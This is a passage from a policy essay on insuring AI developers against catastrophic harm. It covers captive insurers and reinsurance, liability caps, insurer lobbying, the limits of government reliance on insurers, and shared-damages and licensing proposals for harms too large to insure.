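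A law that barred captives would also have to address reinsurance, because an outside insurer could issue the $2 billion policy for a fee and pass the whole risk to the developer's captive. The law could require the insurer to keep a substantial share of the risk, perhaps a quarter, so that it had $500 million at stake.

A rich developer may object, with some justification, that this insurance makes it less careful, because it would otherwise have paid the $2 billion itself. The reply is that developers underestimate the risk and cut corners to beat competitors, and that the insurer would correct both problems. This depends on the insurer monitoring developers well, and the evidence that insurers do so is mixed.

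### The cap as a subsidy

The objection that a liability cap is a subsidy applies to AI as it does to nuclear power. Trout gives the same reply, that bankruptcy limits liability anyway, but he wants the cap set well above what a developer could pay. In 2024 he saw little point in a cap much above $200 billion, and thought premiums would be prohibitive without a cap.

The growth of the industry has weakened the bankruptcy argument. Anthropic is preparing to sell shares at a valuation near $2 trillion, according to Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, so a $200 billion cap would be a tenth of its reported value. If a catastrophe did $500 billion of harm and a developer could raise $300 billion by selling assets and shares, the cap would save it $100 billion at the victims' expense, though the shares might be worth very little after such an event. The case for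 a cap is stronger for small developers, and a legislature could set the cap as a multiple of the developer's value instead of a fixed sum.

### Lobbying and public regulation

Insurers that must cover AI developers might lobby to make the developers harder to sue. Trout replies that lawyers for injured people lobby too, that courts tend to award more when a defendant is insured, and that a study of the American liability reforms of the 1970s and 1980s found surprisingly little sign of insurers' influence. In his 2024 paper, he even expected insurers to lobby for stricter safety rules, as they have sometimes done. But the study concerned ordinary insurers. A mutual owned by a handful of AI companies would also have its owners' political interests, and those owners would usually want less liability.

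A related worry is that governments will leave safety to insurers and never develop their own expertise. Trout calls the concern "very warranted", though he thinks governments and insurers can support each other. Insurers have sometimes developed a safety measure and then pressed the government to require it, as they did with airbags. CSIS accepts that insurers are not democratically accountable and need not consider the public interest beyond their own losses.

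Weil sees an advantage in giving the government a small role. It would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay, but would not judge which models are safe. The cancellation example suggests that the government would have more to do than this. Somebody has to decide which activities must stop, for how long, and whether the insurer was right that the new framework was weaker. A government that relied entirely on insurers would be poorly placed to make those decisions when a developer appealed.

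### Harms too large for any insurer

Weil cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and an AI catastrophe could cost as much. A $2 billion policy would pay one eight-thousandth of that. The insurer would lose $2 billion whether the harm came to $10 billion or $16 trillion, so it has no reason to pay for a precaution that only makes the worst outcomes less severe.

A proposal by Benjamin Gil Friedman, published in Lawfare, would make frontier developers share any catastrophic damages that the responsible company could not pay. If one of five developers owed $300 billion and could find only $200 billion, the other four might pay $25 billion each. Developers would therefore have a reason to care if a rival weakened its safety framework, even if the likely harm was far above $2 billion, unlike an insurer whose policy limit was $2 billion. But the arrangement would work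 only if the other developers stayed solvent, and a disaster that destroyed confidence in AI could bankrupt them all.

Money cannot compensate for human extinction, and the Common Dreams article argues that only licensing, testing before release and a legal power to halt development would work against harm on that scale. Weil largely concedes this. He would keep public oversight of the most extreme risks, require insurers to disclose their risk assessments, and hold them liable for false ones. An insurer's inspectors could then warn the government about a danger not reflected in the premium, but someone would need the legal power to act on the warning.
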